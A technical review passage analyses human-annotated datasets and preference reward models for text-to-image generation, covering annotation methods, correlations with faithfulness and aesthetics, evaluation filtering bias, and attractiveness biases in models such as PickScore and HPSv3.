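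| Score | ResNet-50 | CLIP | RAHF | ImageDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Aesthetics | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Alignment | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Overall | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Faithfulness, scored as alignment, was the hardest of the four scores for RAHF to predict. For ImageDoctor it is the easiest, at 0.80, and aesthetics is the hardest. ImageDoctor's result shows that the annotators' alignment scores were not too noisy for a model to do much better, so RAHF's low figure is due more to the model than to the data.

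ImageDoctor starts from Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with about three billion parameters. Guo and colleagues trained it to locate possible flaws, reason about them in writing and then give scores. When trained only to output scores, it had an average correlation of 0.66 across the four scores, compared with 0.58 for RAHF. Adding written reasoning and a round of reinforcement learning raised the average to 0.72. About half of the improvement over RAHF therefore came without explicit reasoning, probably because Qwen2.5-VL was already better at relating text to pictures.

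Marking the right words was harder for RAHF. Annotators had also marked about 61% of the words it marked, but it found only 34% of the words they marked. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, is about 44%. For "Two cats watering roses in a greenhouse", the annotators marked "two", "watering" and "greenhouse", and RAHF missed "watering".

Models have barely improved at locating prompt errors. RAHF's misalignment heatmaps had a correlation of 0.21 with the human ones, and ImageDoctor's reached 0.23, although its alignment scores were much better. Liang and colleagues suggest that misaligned regions are less well defined than artifacts, which makes the labels noisier. The training method may also contribute. Both models learn heatmaps by minimising squared error, so when annotators might have clicked in any of several places, or nowhere, the prediction with the lowest expected error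 is a faint heatmap spread over all of those places.

### From words to elements

Later datasets mostly changed the unit that annotators mark. In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) replaced single words with elements of meaning, such as an object, an attribute or a location. GPT-4 split each prompt into these elements and wrote a yes-or-no question for each. For the teapot prompt, the questions might be "Is there a teapot?", "Is the teapot red?", "Are there two cups?", "Are the cups white?" and "Is the teapot to the left of the cups?" Annotators then labelled whether each element matched the image.

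If a prompt asks for a red teapot and the image shows a blue one, one annotator marking the wrong words might click "red" and another might click "red teapot". Having GPT-4 split the prompt into fixed elements removes that choice, and Han and colleagues say that this made annotators more consistent. A bad split affects everyone who labels the prompt, so annotators could flag splits that looked wrong, as well as prompts that made no sense.

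EvalMuse-40K has about 40,000 images from 20 generators, including commercial ones such as Midjourney. Half of its 4,000 prompts come from real users, through DiffusionDB, and GPT-4 wrote the other half to test skills such as counting, colour and spatial arrangement. Annotators scored each image's alignment with its prompt from 1 to 5 and noted structural problems in people, animals and objects. For people, they also named the affected body part, such as the face or hands. They did not score aesthetic appeal. Three people labelled each image, and if their alignment scores differed by two points or more, the team collected further annotations, up to six in total.

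The same people scored an image's individual elements and its overall alignment with the prompt. When Han and colleagues averaged the element labels for each image, the average had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the overall alignment score. That is high but far from perfect, so people do not seem to judge faithfulness by counting the elements that match. A missing teapot presumably matters more to them than cups that are slightly cream, although some of the difference between the two scores must be noise.

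*REVEALER* (2025) used the EvalMuse-40K protocol to add element labels to two existing benchmarks that lacked them, MHaluBench and GenAI-Bench. It counts an element as matching if the annotators' answers average at least 0.5, so an even split counts as a match.

Text inside images needs an even finer unit. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge every word that should appear on a sign or label, and mark the gaps where extra words appeared. The score is the number of correct words minus the number of marked gaps, divided by the number of words expected, with a minimum of zero. If a sign should read "fresh tea served daily" and has one misspelling and one extra word, it scores (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5, whereas a single yes-or-no question would record only that the sign is wrong.

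### From disks to brushes and boxes

Eldesokey and colleagues also compared ways of recording artifacts. Six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged images that three generators made from 30 prompts. They first rated each image from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from artifacts, and in another condition they painted over the faulty areas with a digital brush. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance), was 0.39 for the ratings and 0.82 for the brush.

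This supports marking regions, but less strongly than it appears from the two numbers, because the team reduced each painted image to the share of pixels covered. Two annotators who painted different hands of the same size would agree perfectly. The 0.82 shows that people agree on how much of an image is faulty, but they may not agree on which parts. The team kept the 1-to-5 scale for aesthetic quality.

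Two other datasets concentrate on artifacts and include written descriptions of faults. *MagicMirror* (2025) has 343,269 annotated images. Annotators could give each image several labels from a layered list of artifact types, and for a subset they also described where each artifact was and what was wrong. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) introduced GenBlemish-27K, which has 27,507 faulty regions in 6,025 images from more than 20 generators. Like RichHF-18K, it marks faults with disks of 1/20 of the image height, but it also gives each region a category and a short description. A language model expanded the annotators' descriptions, and experts checked the final labels.

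*Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SDG-30K, the closest successor to RichHF-18K. The dataset records each artifact or prompt error with a box around the fault, a label for its type and a written reason. Its 30,096 images come from four recent generators, including FLUX.2-dev, and use prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The 112 annotators spent about 1,085 hours on the images, or roughly two minutes per image. They went over each image twice and were not allowed to give vague reasons such as "looks wrong".

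Their guidelines define an artifact as a flaw that does not depend on the prompt. If the prompt specifies blue eyes, green eyes are a prompt error and misshapen eyes are an artifact. Deliberate stylisation, such as cubist distortion, is neither. But annotators will often have to read the prompt to know whether a distortion was deliberate, so this exception has much the same effect as "unless specified in the text caption". Prompt errors also include extra objects, which are not on RichHF-18K's list.

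Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that disks record faults poorly, because a disk's size does not depend on the size of the fault and a heatmap cannot attach a reason to each fault. They say that annotators chose the radius. That is wrong for RichHF-18K, which used a fixed radius, but the objection about size still applies. In SDG-30K, the average box for a prompt error covers about ten times the area of the average box for an artifact, so a small disk suits an artifact such as a fused finger much better than a prompt error such as a person in the wrong pose.

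The team also tested how well models detect prompt errors in RichHF-18K's test images. When they counted any predicted heatmap value above 0.10 as a detection, ImageDoctor found a prompt error in 14% of the images that had one. Their own model, which predicts boxes and was not trained on RichHF-18K, found one in 50% of those images. Predicting boxes may explain part of the difference, but the models were also trained on different data.

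SDG-30K also gives each fault an importance score from 1 to 100, which comes from Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, rather than from the annotators. Gemini's instructions rank visual prominence first and the effect on the image's meaning second. A conspicuous smear can therefore outrank a small error that contradicts the prompt, which brings back some of the trade-off between looks and faithfulness that separate labels were meant to avoid. When people rated 500 of the faults on five levels of importance, their ratings matched Gemini's 65% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time.

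About 25% of the images have no faults, 36% have only artifacts, 16% have only prompt errors and 23% have both. So 41% are free of artifacts, compared with about 10% in RichHF-18K. Newer generators probably account for much of the difference, but the annotators also followed different rules. In RichHF-18K, a single click by one of three annotators was enough to mark an image.

The same percentages show that, across the whole dataset, images without artifacts are about as likely to match their prompts as images with them. Prompt errors appear in 39% of the images with an artifact (23.1 out of 58.6) and in 39% of the images without one (16.3 out of 41.4). The calculation pools four generators and ignores how serious each fault is, so a link could still exist within one generator or among the worst faults.

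## What do scores trained on single choices measure?

Because RichHF-18K has separate human scores for each image, researchers can check a preference model against one quality at a time. Liang and colleagues ran the published PickScore model, unchanged, on their roughly 1,000 test images and computed its rank correlation with each human score. They also tested CLIP before and after training it on RichHF-18K.

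| Human score | PickScore | CLIP, untuned | CLIP, tuned on RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (faithfulness) | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetics | 0.14 | – | 0.36 |
| Plausibility | 0.03 | – | 0.38 |
| Overall | 0.23 | – | 0.35 |

If PickScore mainly rewarded good looks, its highest correlation should be with aesthetics. Instead, it follows faithfulness more closely than looks and hardly registers artifacts. The standard error for this many images is roughly 0.03, so the correlation with aesthetics is weak but real, while the one with plausibility could be zero. PickScore also agrees with the annotators about faithfulness better than untuned CLIP does, so learning from people's choices may have improved that agreement. (The CLIP baseline may not be the version that PickScore started from.)

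*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark for faithfulness, instead describes PickScore as tracking aesthetic appeal far more than fine-grained faithfulness, because Pick-a-Pic asked for an open-ended verdict and CLIP handles combinations of objects and attributes poorly. These are good reasons to expect a bias towards looks, but the correlations above suggest the opposite. Both could be partly right if PickScore falls when a teapot is missing but not when it is on the wrong side of the cups.

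The tuned CLIP reached 0.38 on plausibility with only 16,000 training images, so CLIP's architecture alone doesn't explain why PickScore fails to detect artifacts. PickScore was trained on far more data, over 580,000 choices. But most Pick-a-Pic images had some artifact, so users often chose between two flawed images, and such choices give little evidence about artifacts.

### Comparing scores across prompts

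These correlations have a serious problem because they compare images made from different prompts. PickScore was trained only to rank images made from the same prompt, and that training does little to make its scores comparable between prompts.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Two images come from the easy prompt "female portrait photo" and two from the harder prompt about the teapot and cups:

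| Image | Faithfulness | Appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait 1 | 5 | 2 | 23 |
| Portrait 2 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Teapot 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Teapot 2 | 1 | 5 | 21 |

Across the four images, the score has a rank correlation of 0.6 with faithfulness and zero with appeal. But for each prompt, the more attractive and less faithful image gets the higher score. The positive correlation arises only because portraits score higher than teapots and are also easier to generate faithfully. A generator trained on this score would learn to produce the less faithful image for each prompt.

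The distortion could also be harmless. If the differences between prompts are unrelated to any of the human scores, they only add noise, which weakens all four correlations in the same proportion, so faithfulness would still have the highest correlation and plausibility the lowest. For example, if these differences account for three quarters of the variation in PickScore, each linear correlation is half as large as it would otherwise be.

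PickScore is better than human experts at predicting which of two images a user will pick, yet its correlation with the annotators' overall scores is only 0.23. This suggests that differences between prompts matter. But the low correlation must also come partly from the different raters, since the annotators had not written the prompts and followed written definitions.

The published correlations pool all the images, but comparing the two images for each prompt would be a fairer test. The same images would allow this, since they come from Pick-a-Pic's test set, which has one pair for each of 500 prompts not used to train PickScore. Subtracting one image's ratings from the other's would show which quality best predicts the difference in PickScore within a pair.

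### Comparisons with CLIP

The HPS and PickScore teams each compared their model with CLIP and found a shift towards aesthetic appeal. Wu and colleagues plotted the first version of HPS against CLIP's score for images that Stable Diffusion made from captions of everyday photographs. The two scores tended to rise together, but the team concluded that HPS puts more weight on aesthetic quality and less on a direct match with the prompt. They compared this to an "alignment tax", a term from a 2022 paper on the language model InstructGPT for the abilities a model loses when its developers train it to suit human preferences.

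In validation pairs on which PickScore and CLIP disagreed, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favoured the more attractive image, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt". Neither team measured how often this happened. Both teams based their observations on looking at images, without separate human ratings of faithfulness and appeal.

It is also weak criticism of a preference model to say that it puts less weight on the prompt than CLIP does. CLIP was trained only to match pictures with text, so any model that predicts human choices better will probably put relatively more weight on other things, unless people care only about the prompt. A comparison with CLIP can't show whether the model puts less weight on the prompt than people do, which is the real concern. CLIP is also a poor measure of faithfulness, since its scores have a correlation of only 0.13 with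 the annotators' ratings. A preference model may therefore disagree with CLIP because CLIP scored the match wrongly.

Both preference models predict choices better than CLIP. In a study of 398 pairs, each with one image from DALL·E and one from Stable Diffusion, Wu and colleagues found that HPS matched individual participants' choices 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.8% for CLIP and 63.5% for other participants. On Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's accuracy was almost ten points higher than CLIP's, so when the two disagreed, PickScore matched the user's choice more often. In at least some of the cases that Kirstain and colleagues noticed, the user had probably preferred the prettier image too.

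### How well do looks alone predict choices?

Several teams have also tested an aesthetic predictor, which adds a small network, trained on people's ratings of photographs and generated images, to CLIP's image encoder. It receives no prompt, so it can't predict people's choices by checking faithfulness. The table below compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of CLIP, HPS v1 and PickScore. For the MHP dataset, Zhang and colleagues collected separate and overall judgements of the same pairs, and the table uses the overall ones.

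| Choices to predict | Chance | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | HPS v1 | PickScore | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 (usually one of four) | 26.1 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 43.5 | – | 42.0 |
| Pick-a-Pic (pairs, with ties) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 68.0 |
| ImageReward (pairs) | 50 | 57.4 | 57.1 | 61.2 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| HPD v2 (pairs) | 50 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 78.1 |
| MHP, overall (pairs) | 50 | 62.9 | 63.7 | – | – | – |

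The last column combines two different measures. For HPD v1 and Pick-a-Pic, it shows how often outsiders guessed the user's choice, while for ImageReward and HPD v2 it shows how often two annotators agreed. The CLIP column also mixes versions of different sizes.

On HPD v1, the aesthetic predictor did almost as well as CLIP, although it had no access to the prompt. The 1.5-point gap is not much larger than the sampling error for 5,000 choices. Images in a batch differed only in their random seed, so there was often little difference in faithfulness for CLIP to detect.

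On Pick-a-Pic, the same kind of predictor did no better than chance. The scoring rule makes it hard to tell whether this means Pick-a-Pic's users cared less about looks than the Discord users behind HPD v1. A model gets one point for matching the user's label, half a point if only one of them calls a tie, and nothing otherwise. Its prediction counts as a tie when its probabilities for the two images are close enough, and Kirstain and colleagues tuned that threshold for each model. A model that called every pair a tie would get half a point for each clear choice and a full point for each real tie. If users marked 68 ties among the 500 test pairs, its accuracy would be 56.8%.

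That is probably where the chance figure comes from, and the aesthetic predictor may have reached 56.8% in the same way. With 68 ties, a model that always picks an image must get about 58% of the clear choices right to beat one that always declares a tie. The predictor was right on 57.4% of ImageReward's pairs, and a link that weak wouldn't show up on Pick-a-Pic. So the result rules out only a strong link between this predictor's scores and users' choices.

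Differences between the images could also explain the contrast. Pick-a-Pic's pairs often came from different generators or guidance scales, so the two images could differ more in faithfulness than those in an HPD v1 batch. The predictor is also only one measure of appeal, learned from other people's ratings. Pick-a-Pic's users may have cared a great deal about looks but had different tastes.

Another experiment by Kirstain and colleagues supports this last explanation. They used different scores to pick one image from a hundred, and human raters preferred PickScore's selection to CLIP's 71.3% of the time, to the aesthetic predictor's 85.1%, and to the generator's ordinary output 71.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then prefer the ordinary output to the aesthetic predictor's selection about 70% of the time, so choosing by the predictor alone seems to have made the images worse.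 PickScore evidently measures something more than this predictor does, but it isn't clear whether it measures faithfulness or models users' taste better.

HPD v2 gives the opposite result. In the HPS v2 paper, Wu and colleagues report that the aesthetic predictor was right 76.8% of the time and CLIP 65.1%. This is roughly what one would expect, since HPD v2's guide told annotators to put looks first in most conflicts. But Zhang and colleagues also tested both kinds of model on HPD v2 and found a much smaller lead for the aesthetic predictor, 72.6% to 71.2%. Different versions of the models could explain the discrepancy.

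HPD v2's test set also includes images from several weak generators, which makes many of the choices easy. HPS v2 was right on 98.8% of the pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, but on only 72.0% of those comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. An aesthetic predictor could do well on the GLIDE pairs by recognising the output of a poor generator, whether people had chosen for faithfulness or appeal.

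HPS v2 scores don't depend only on looks either. Wu and colleagues note that CogView2 produces images of high aesthetic quality but is harder to control with a prompt. HPS v2 gave it a lower average score than Stable Diffusion 1.4 in all four styles they tested, though the difference was negligible for concept art. If only looks counted, CogView2 would probably have scored higher, but this is evidence from just one generator.

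### Freezing half of the model

The HPS v2 paper also tests which part of the model has to change to predict people's choices. Like PickScore, HPS v2 is a fine-tuned CLIP. Wu and colleagues varied how many layers of its image and text encoders could change during training and measured accuracy on HPD v2:

| What could change during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned CLIP) | 65.1% |
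| Text encoder only (last 11 layers) | 78.4% |
| Image encoder only (last 20 layers) | 82.9% |
| Both encoders, best setting | 83.3% |

Training the image encoder alone achieves about 98% of the total improvement. Training the text encoder as well adds only 0.4 points, which is close to the variation between different numbers of text layers. By contrast, adding image-encoder training to text-encoder training gains almost five points. Even five trainable image layers, with the usual eleven text layers, were enough to reach 82.3%. The model could therefore make nearly all of this improvement without processing prompts differently, which suggests that it mostly learned to recognize new things in images.

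Tuning only CLIP's image encoder can still make the model a better judge of faithfulness, and not just of beauty. Suppose a prompt asks for two cups and untuned CLIP is bad at counting them. If the image encoder learns to represent the number of cups better, its vector for a correct image can move closer to the prompt's vector, which stays fixed. CLIP's text encoder may also have been good enough before tuning, in which case freezing it would do little harm even if the prompt mattered a great deal.

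Changes to the text encoder are just as ambiguous. Suppose that training adds the same vector v to the text vector of every prompt. Leaving aside the rescaling of vectors to length one, the score becomes

[E_txt(x) + v] · E_img(y) = E_txt(x) · E_img(y) + v · E_img(y)

The first term is CLIP's original comparison of the prompt x with the image y. The second term depends only on the image, so it amounts to an aesthetic predictor inside the text encoder. This may be how the model reached 78.4% with a frozen image encoder, slightly above the separate aesthetic predictor's 76.8%.

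Freezing an encoder therefore can't separate what the model learned about looks from what it learned about faithfulness. A more direct test would replace each prompt with a blank or unrelated one and measure how far accuracy falls. If it barely fell, the model would be ignoring the prompt. The figures may also be slightly too high, because Wu and colleagues tuned the training settings on the test set.

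### Newer models and separate choices

*HPSv3++* reports a test that avoids comparing prompts. For each prompt in HPDv3++, annotators chose which of six Qwen-Image pictures followed the text best and which followed it worst, then chose the best and worst for aesthetics. Each best–worst pair is one test of a preference model. There are 4,465 pairs for text-following and 5,720 for aesthetics.

HPSv3, which was trained on overall choices, gave the higher score to the image annotators preferred in 73.3% of the text-following pairs and 74.8% of the aesthetic pairs (74.5% in another of the paper's tables). At face value, HPSv3 measures both qualities about equally well. But the aesthetic figure also reflects plausibility, because the question annotators answered covered both.

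But the team had used HPSv3 to help select the pairs. After the annotators finished, the team ran HPSv3 and a vision-language model on every pair and discarded those where both models' choices differed from the human label. This step therefore removed only pairs that HPSv3 had got wrong. It reduced the text-following pairs from about 145,000 to 95,000 and the aesthetic pairs from about 164,000 to 117,000.

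If the test pairs went through the same filter at the same rate, HPSv3 would have been right on about 48% of the original text-following pairs (73.3% of 95,000, divided by 145,000) and, by the same calculation, about 53% of the aesthetics pairs. Both figures are close to chance. Some of the discarded labels were presumably human mistakes, since six images from one strong generator can be hard to tell apart. Even so, the published accuracies probably make HPSv3 look much better at judging either quality than it is.

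A second version of HPSv3 in the same paper, built on a newer vision-language model, also suggests that the filter favoured the original. It predicted overall choices on HPDv3 slightly better than the original, with 77.6% against 76.9%, but was right on only 67.4% of the text-following pairs and 67.2% of the aesthetic pairs. The only obvious reason for it to be worse at both separate judgements is that the original had helped to choose the pairs. Its two figures are again almost equal.

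The gap is larger on MJ-Bench, an older benchmark with separate pairs for alignment and image quality. HPSv3 was right on 69.0% of the alignment pairs and 97.6% of the quality pairs. This fits the idea that preference models score the look of an image more accurately than its faithfulness to the prompt, but the quality pairs may have been easier.

HPSv3++, which was trained on the separate choices in HPDv3++, reached 88.1% accuracy on text-following and 79.1% on aesthetics. Its text-following accuracy was 79.8% after the first stage of training, which used both kinds of choice. It rose to its final level in a second stage, where the only human labels were aesthetic. That stage also used unlabelled images from several generators, which may explain part of the gain. Another possible explanation is that the images annotators judged most faithful were often the ones they found most attractive.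 In that case, HPDv3++ contains few conflicts between the two qualities, and high accuracy on both sets of pairs doesn't show which image a model would score higher when they do conflict.

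## Do preference models favour a good-looking image that breaks the prompt?

To find out which quality a preference model weights more heavily, researchers need pairs in which one image is more attractive and the other is more faithful to the prompt. Ordinary prompts may produce few clear examples of such pairs, because someone who asks for a red teapot usually wants a good-looking picture of it too.

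Faithfulness and aesthetic appeal conflict when a prompt asks for something unattractive, such as "a dim, blurry photo of a red teapot to the left of two white cups". A sharp, sunlit image of the teapot and cups is more attractive but less faithful, so a model that scores only looks will choose it over a dim, blurry image that follows the prompt.

### Asking for a bad picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, built a test on this idea. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs from COCO, and took faults from VisionReward's labelling guidelines, which describe what a bad image looks like in qualities such as lighting, clarity, colour, background and emotion. For each caption, they chose two to four of these qualities at random. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, then rewrote the caption to ask for the matching faults.

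Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Preference models then scored both images against the rewritten prompt. A preference model's scores counted as correct if the image that matched the rewritten prompt better got the higher score. Qwen3-VL-235B judged which image matched better, and the team dropped ties.

The test covered six preference models, including MPS, which Zhang and colleagues trained on their MHP dataset, and HPSv2.1, a later version of HPS v2. It also covered CLIP and BLIP, which match images with text but were not trained on people's preferences.

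| Model | Started from | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | – | 96.5% | 0.972 | 0.888 |
| CLIP | – | 91.3% | 0.954 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 85.1% | 0.919 | 0.713 |
| HPS v1 | CLIP | 83.5% | 0.910 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 76.2% | 0.854 | 0.709 |
| MPS | CLIP | 70.6% | 0.827 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | 56.5% | 0.711 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | a vision-language model | 38.1% | 0.541 | 0.385 |

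HPSv3 did worse than a coin toss, and every preference model did worse than both CLIP and BLIP. The accuracies need some care, because the right answer was nearly always the same. F1 gives no credit for correctly choosing the original image, so comparing it with accuracy shows how often that was the right choice. For most of the models, the two figures imply that the deliberately unattractive image was right in about nine pairs out of ten. A model that always chose it would therefore score about 90%, close to CLIP's result. (BLIP's accuracy and F1 don't quite fit this pattern, so one of them may be slightly off.)

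AUROC is less sensitive to this imbalance. It measures how often a model has a stronger preference for the image from the rewritten prompt when that image is the right choice than when it is the wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. CLIP and BLIP still come out ahead, at 0.81 and 0.89. HPSv3 scored 0.385, which means its preference for that image tended to be stronger when the image was the wrong choice. This is probably because the generator had failed to add the requested faults in those pairs and had made another attractive picture, which HPSv3 scored highly.

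### Poor reading or a taste for looks?

A preference model could fail this test because it can't match a request for dim light and clashing colours to the right image. Most of these preference models started from CLIP or BLIP, so comparing them with those models helps test this explanation. If the starting model can make the match and the preference model often can't, the difference probably comes from the preference training. HPSv2.1 scored 35 points below CLIP, and ImageReward scored 20 points below BLIP.

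The comparison isn't exact, since Guo and colleagues tested one size of CLIP and some preference models may have been built on another. On RichHF-18K's images, which represent ordinary prompts, PickScore's scores followed the annotators' faithfulness ratings more closely than untuned CLIP's did. This suggests that training on choices didn't damage the model's general ability to match images to prompts.

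HPSv3 has no such comparison because it did not start from CLIP or BLIP. A model that couldn't process the prompts and had no preference for attractive images would be right about half the time. HPSv3 was right 38.1% of the time, which suggests that it favours the more attractive image. We can't tell from this figure whether HPSv3 encoded the request but gave more weight to looks, or failed to encode it.

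The ranking partly fits the instructions given to the datasets' annotators. A model that learned HPD v2's rule about severely blurry images well should fail many of these pairs, and HPSv3 was trained partly on that dataset. PickScore, whose training data came with no such rule, did best of the six. However, the models also differ in many other ways. Nobody asked people which of Guo and colleagues' images they would choose, so the test shows how far the scores depart from faithfulness, not how badly they predict preferences.

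### Was the right image really right?

Qwen3-VL-235B both wrote the prompts and judged the images, so it might favour images generated from its own wording. To check, Guo and colleagues had 18 people label 40 images, with ten images per person. Excluding ties, the model's judgements matched theirs 92.3% of the time.

That leaves an error rate of about 8%, which is too small to explain HPSv3's result. Even if all those errors had counted against HPSv3, correcting them would raise its accuracy to only about 46%. But the sample had only 40 images, and the team had removed any that might trigger negative emotions, even though negative emotion is one of the qualities being tested. GPT-5-Chat, the second judge, agreed with Qwen on 85.3% of the pairs. The team counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as votes for the original image, which lowered the agreement rate.

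The pairs also test only one kind of faithfulness, which is whether the image has the requested style or flaw. The rewritten prompt mainly changed how the picture should look, so an image made from the original caption should still show the right objects. A model that chooses that image wouldn't necessarily prefer a beautiful blue teapot to a plain red one when the prompt asks for red, or overlook a missing cup.

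Guo and colleagues give no figure for how common such prompts are, but they are probably rare. That would make the result matter less in practice, and it could also help explain it. If hardly anyone in the training data asked for blur, blurry images lost almost every comparison, and the model had little chance to learn that blur is sometimes what the prompt calls for. It may weigh the prompt more sensibly for requests that are common in the training data.

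Some conflicts of this kind arise from ordinary requests, though. A user might want a picture of an angry man or a frightened child. Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana, a Google image generator, to make pictures expressing happiness and then edit them to show anger, fear or sadness, leaving the rest as unchanged as possible. They gave each model a prompt for the negative emotion and counted how often it scored the matching image higher:

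| Emotion in the prompt | BLIP | HPS v2 | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 96% | 70% | 55% | 19% |
| Fear | 79% | 64% | 49% | 32% |
| Sadness | 95% | 88% | 77% | 44% |

This is a cleaner test than the first, because the two images should differ only in the emotion. HPSv3 preferred the happy version in about four out of five cases where the prompt asked for anger. HPS v2 did much better, so training on human choices doesn't necessarily produce a strong bias against negative emotions.

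Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* that generators trained on preference scores drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon style. They mention this as a fault they had to guard against, but don't say how often it occurred.

Guo and colleagues also scored real paintings, with less convincing results. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while Nano Banana's ordinary images averaged 12.1. The painting scored low even though its caption specified Fauvism, the style it helped to start. About 10,000 other artworks also scored lower than generated images. But each painting had its own caption, and preference scores are hard to compare across prompts. Most of these models were also trained on few paintings, if any.

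The bias may also spread to generators trained on preference models' scores. For each generator, Guo and colleagues counted how often the image made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt better than the image made from the original caption did. This happened for 56.0% of prompts with FLUX Dev, but for 36.3% with DanceFlux, a version trained further on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore lowered the rate only slightly, from 70.7% to 68.7%, and the change was not statistically significant. HPSv2.1 and PickScore came in the same order in the first test, though the training methods and generators also differed here.

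### People rank attractive faces higher

Guo and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the bias begins with the models or with the people whose choices the models learn from. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) examines both, using pictures of faces.

Mannering and colleagues started from the halo effect, the tendency to judge unrelated traits more favourably because of one attractive trait. Psychologists have long found that people credit attractive individuals with other good qualities, such as happiness and success. Mannering and colleagues cite a study by Makowski and colleagues that found something similar for images. The researchers showed people real faces and asked which were generated by AI, and the more attractive faces seemed more real to them.

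Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. One group ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". The instructions described all the images as AI-generated, but half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Afterwards, participants rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

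The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, since neither should contain a generator's mistakes. For each participant, the team averaged the difference in attractiveness between the higher-ranked photograph and the lower-ranked one. Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher both when asked to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when asked for their aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006).

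The fidelity result is the more important of the two. People may reasonably put an attractive face first when asked for their aesthetic preference, but doing so when asked about the image quality of two equally good photographs looks like a halo effect. Faces that participants found more trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

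Attractiveness had a stronger effect when the instructions mentioned aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). This suggests that the wording of instructions can change how much bias enters a dataset, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only about two dozen people, and the test was one-sided, so it covered only an effect in the direction the team expected. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it just above the usual 0.05 threshold. People who spent longer on the survey tended to show less bias, but that result wasn't significant.

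Two other problems affect the whole study. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so a high rank may have led to a high rating rather than the reverse. The team also assumed that the photographs were of equal quality. None carried CelebA-HQ's label for blurry images, but attractive celebrities might still have been photographed in better light or with better cameras. Part of the apparent halo effect could therefore be a correct judgement of the photograph's quality.

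### The same face, made more attractive

Mannering and colleagues then tested the preference models. They took 100 CelebA-HQ faces and used an editing model to change one attribute at a time, such as age, hair colour or attractiveness. Each of the dataset's 40 attributes got four random edit strengths per face, which made 16,000 images. Preference models scored them all against the caption "a photo of a face". The table gives the correlation between the strength of the attractiveness edit and the score:

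| Preference model | Correlation with attractiveness |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute for all of these models except ImageReward, though having a pointy nose tied with it for MPS. Attractiveness wasn't among the five most strongly correlated attributes for CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor, neither of which learned from choices between generated images. This again suggests that preference training matters.

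But these results don't show unfaithfulness, because every edited picture is still a photo of a face and so matches the caption equally well. The differences in score must come from something else. A model that predicts people's choices should prefer attractive faces here if people do. Some developers want this preference. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for portraits that deliberately optimises facial attractiveness, alongside a separate reward for faithfulness to the prompt.

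When a language model wrote a caption for each image, the correlation with attractiveness usually fell. It disappeared for ImageReward but remained for the other four models. More detailed captions presumably make the score depend on more than the look of the face, but the scores are then harder to compare because they come from different prompts.

The editing model may also have changed more than attractiveness. If a more attractive face also came out smoother or sharper, the score could reflect image quality. Mannering and colleagues therefore also ran HPSv3 on unedited photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 in two collections, CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, so attractiveness can account for about 12% of the variation in scores. The correlation is weaker than for the edited faces, as expected, since real photographs differ in many other ways.

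The team also used LASSO, a regression method that removes weak predictors as a penalty increases, to see which of CelebA-HQ's 40 attributes best predicted HPSv3's scores. The "attractive" label stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. But the "attractive" label may reflect good lighting or a professional photographer as well as the face.

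One illustration by Mannering and colleagues tests attractiveness against plausibility rather than faithfulness. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, made an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. The much newer GPT-Image-2 made an unattractive version with no obvious faults. PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the attractive face higher. PickScore gave it 20.52 and the other 20.03, a gap that corresponds to a 62% chance that a person would choose the attractive face. A single hand-picked pair can't show how often this happens, but the result fits PickScore's near-zero correlation with plausibility on RichHF-18K.

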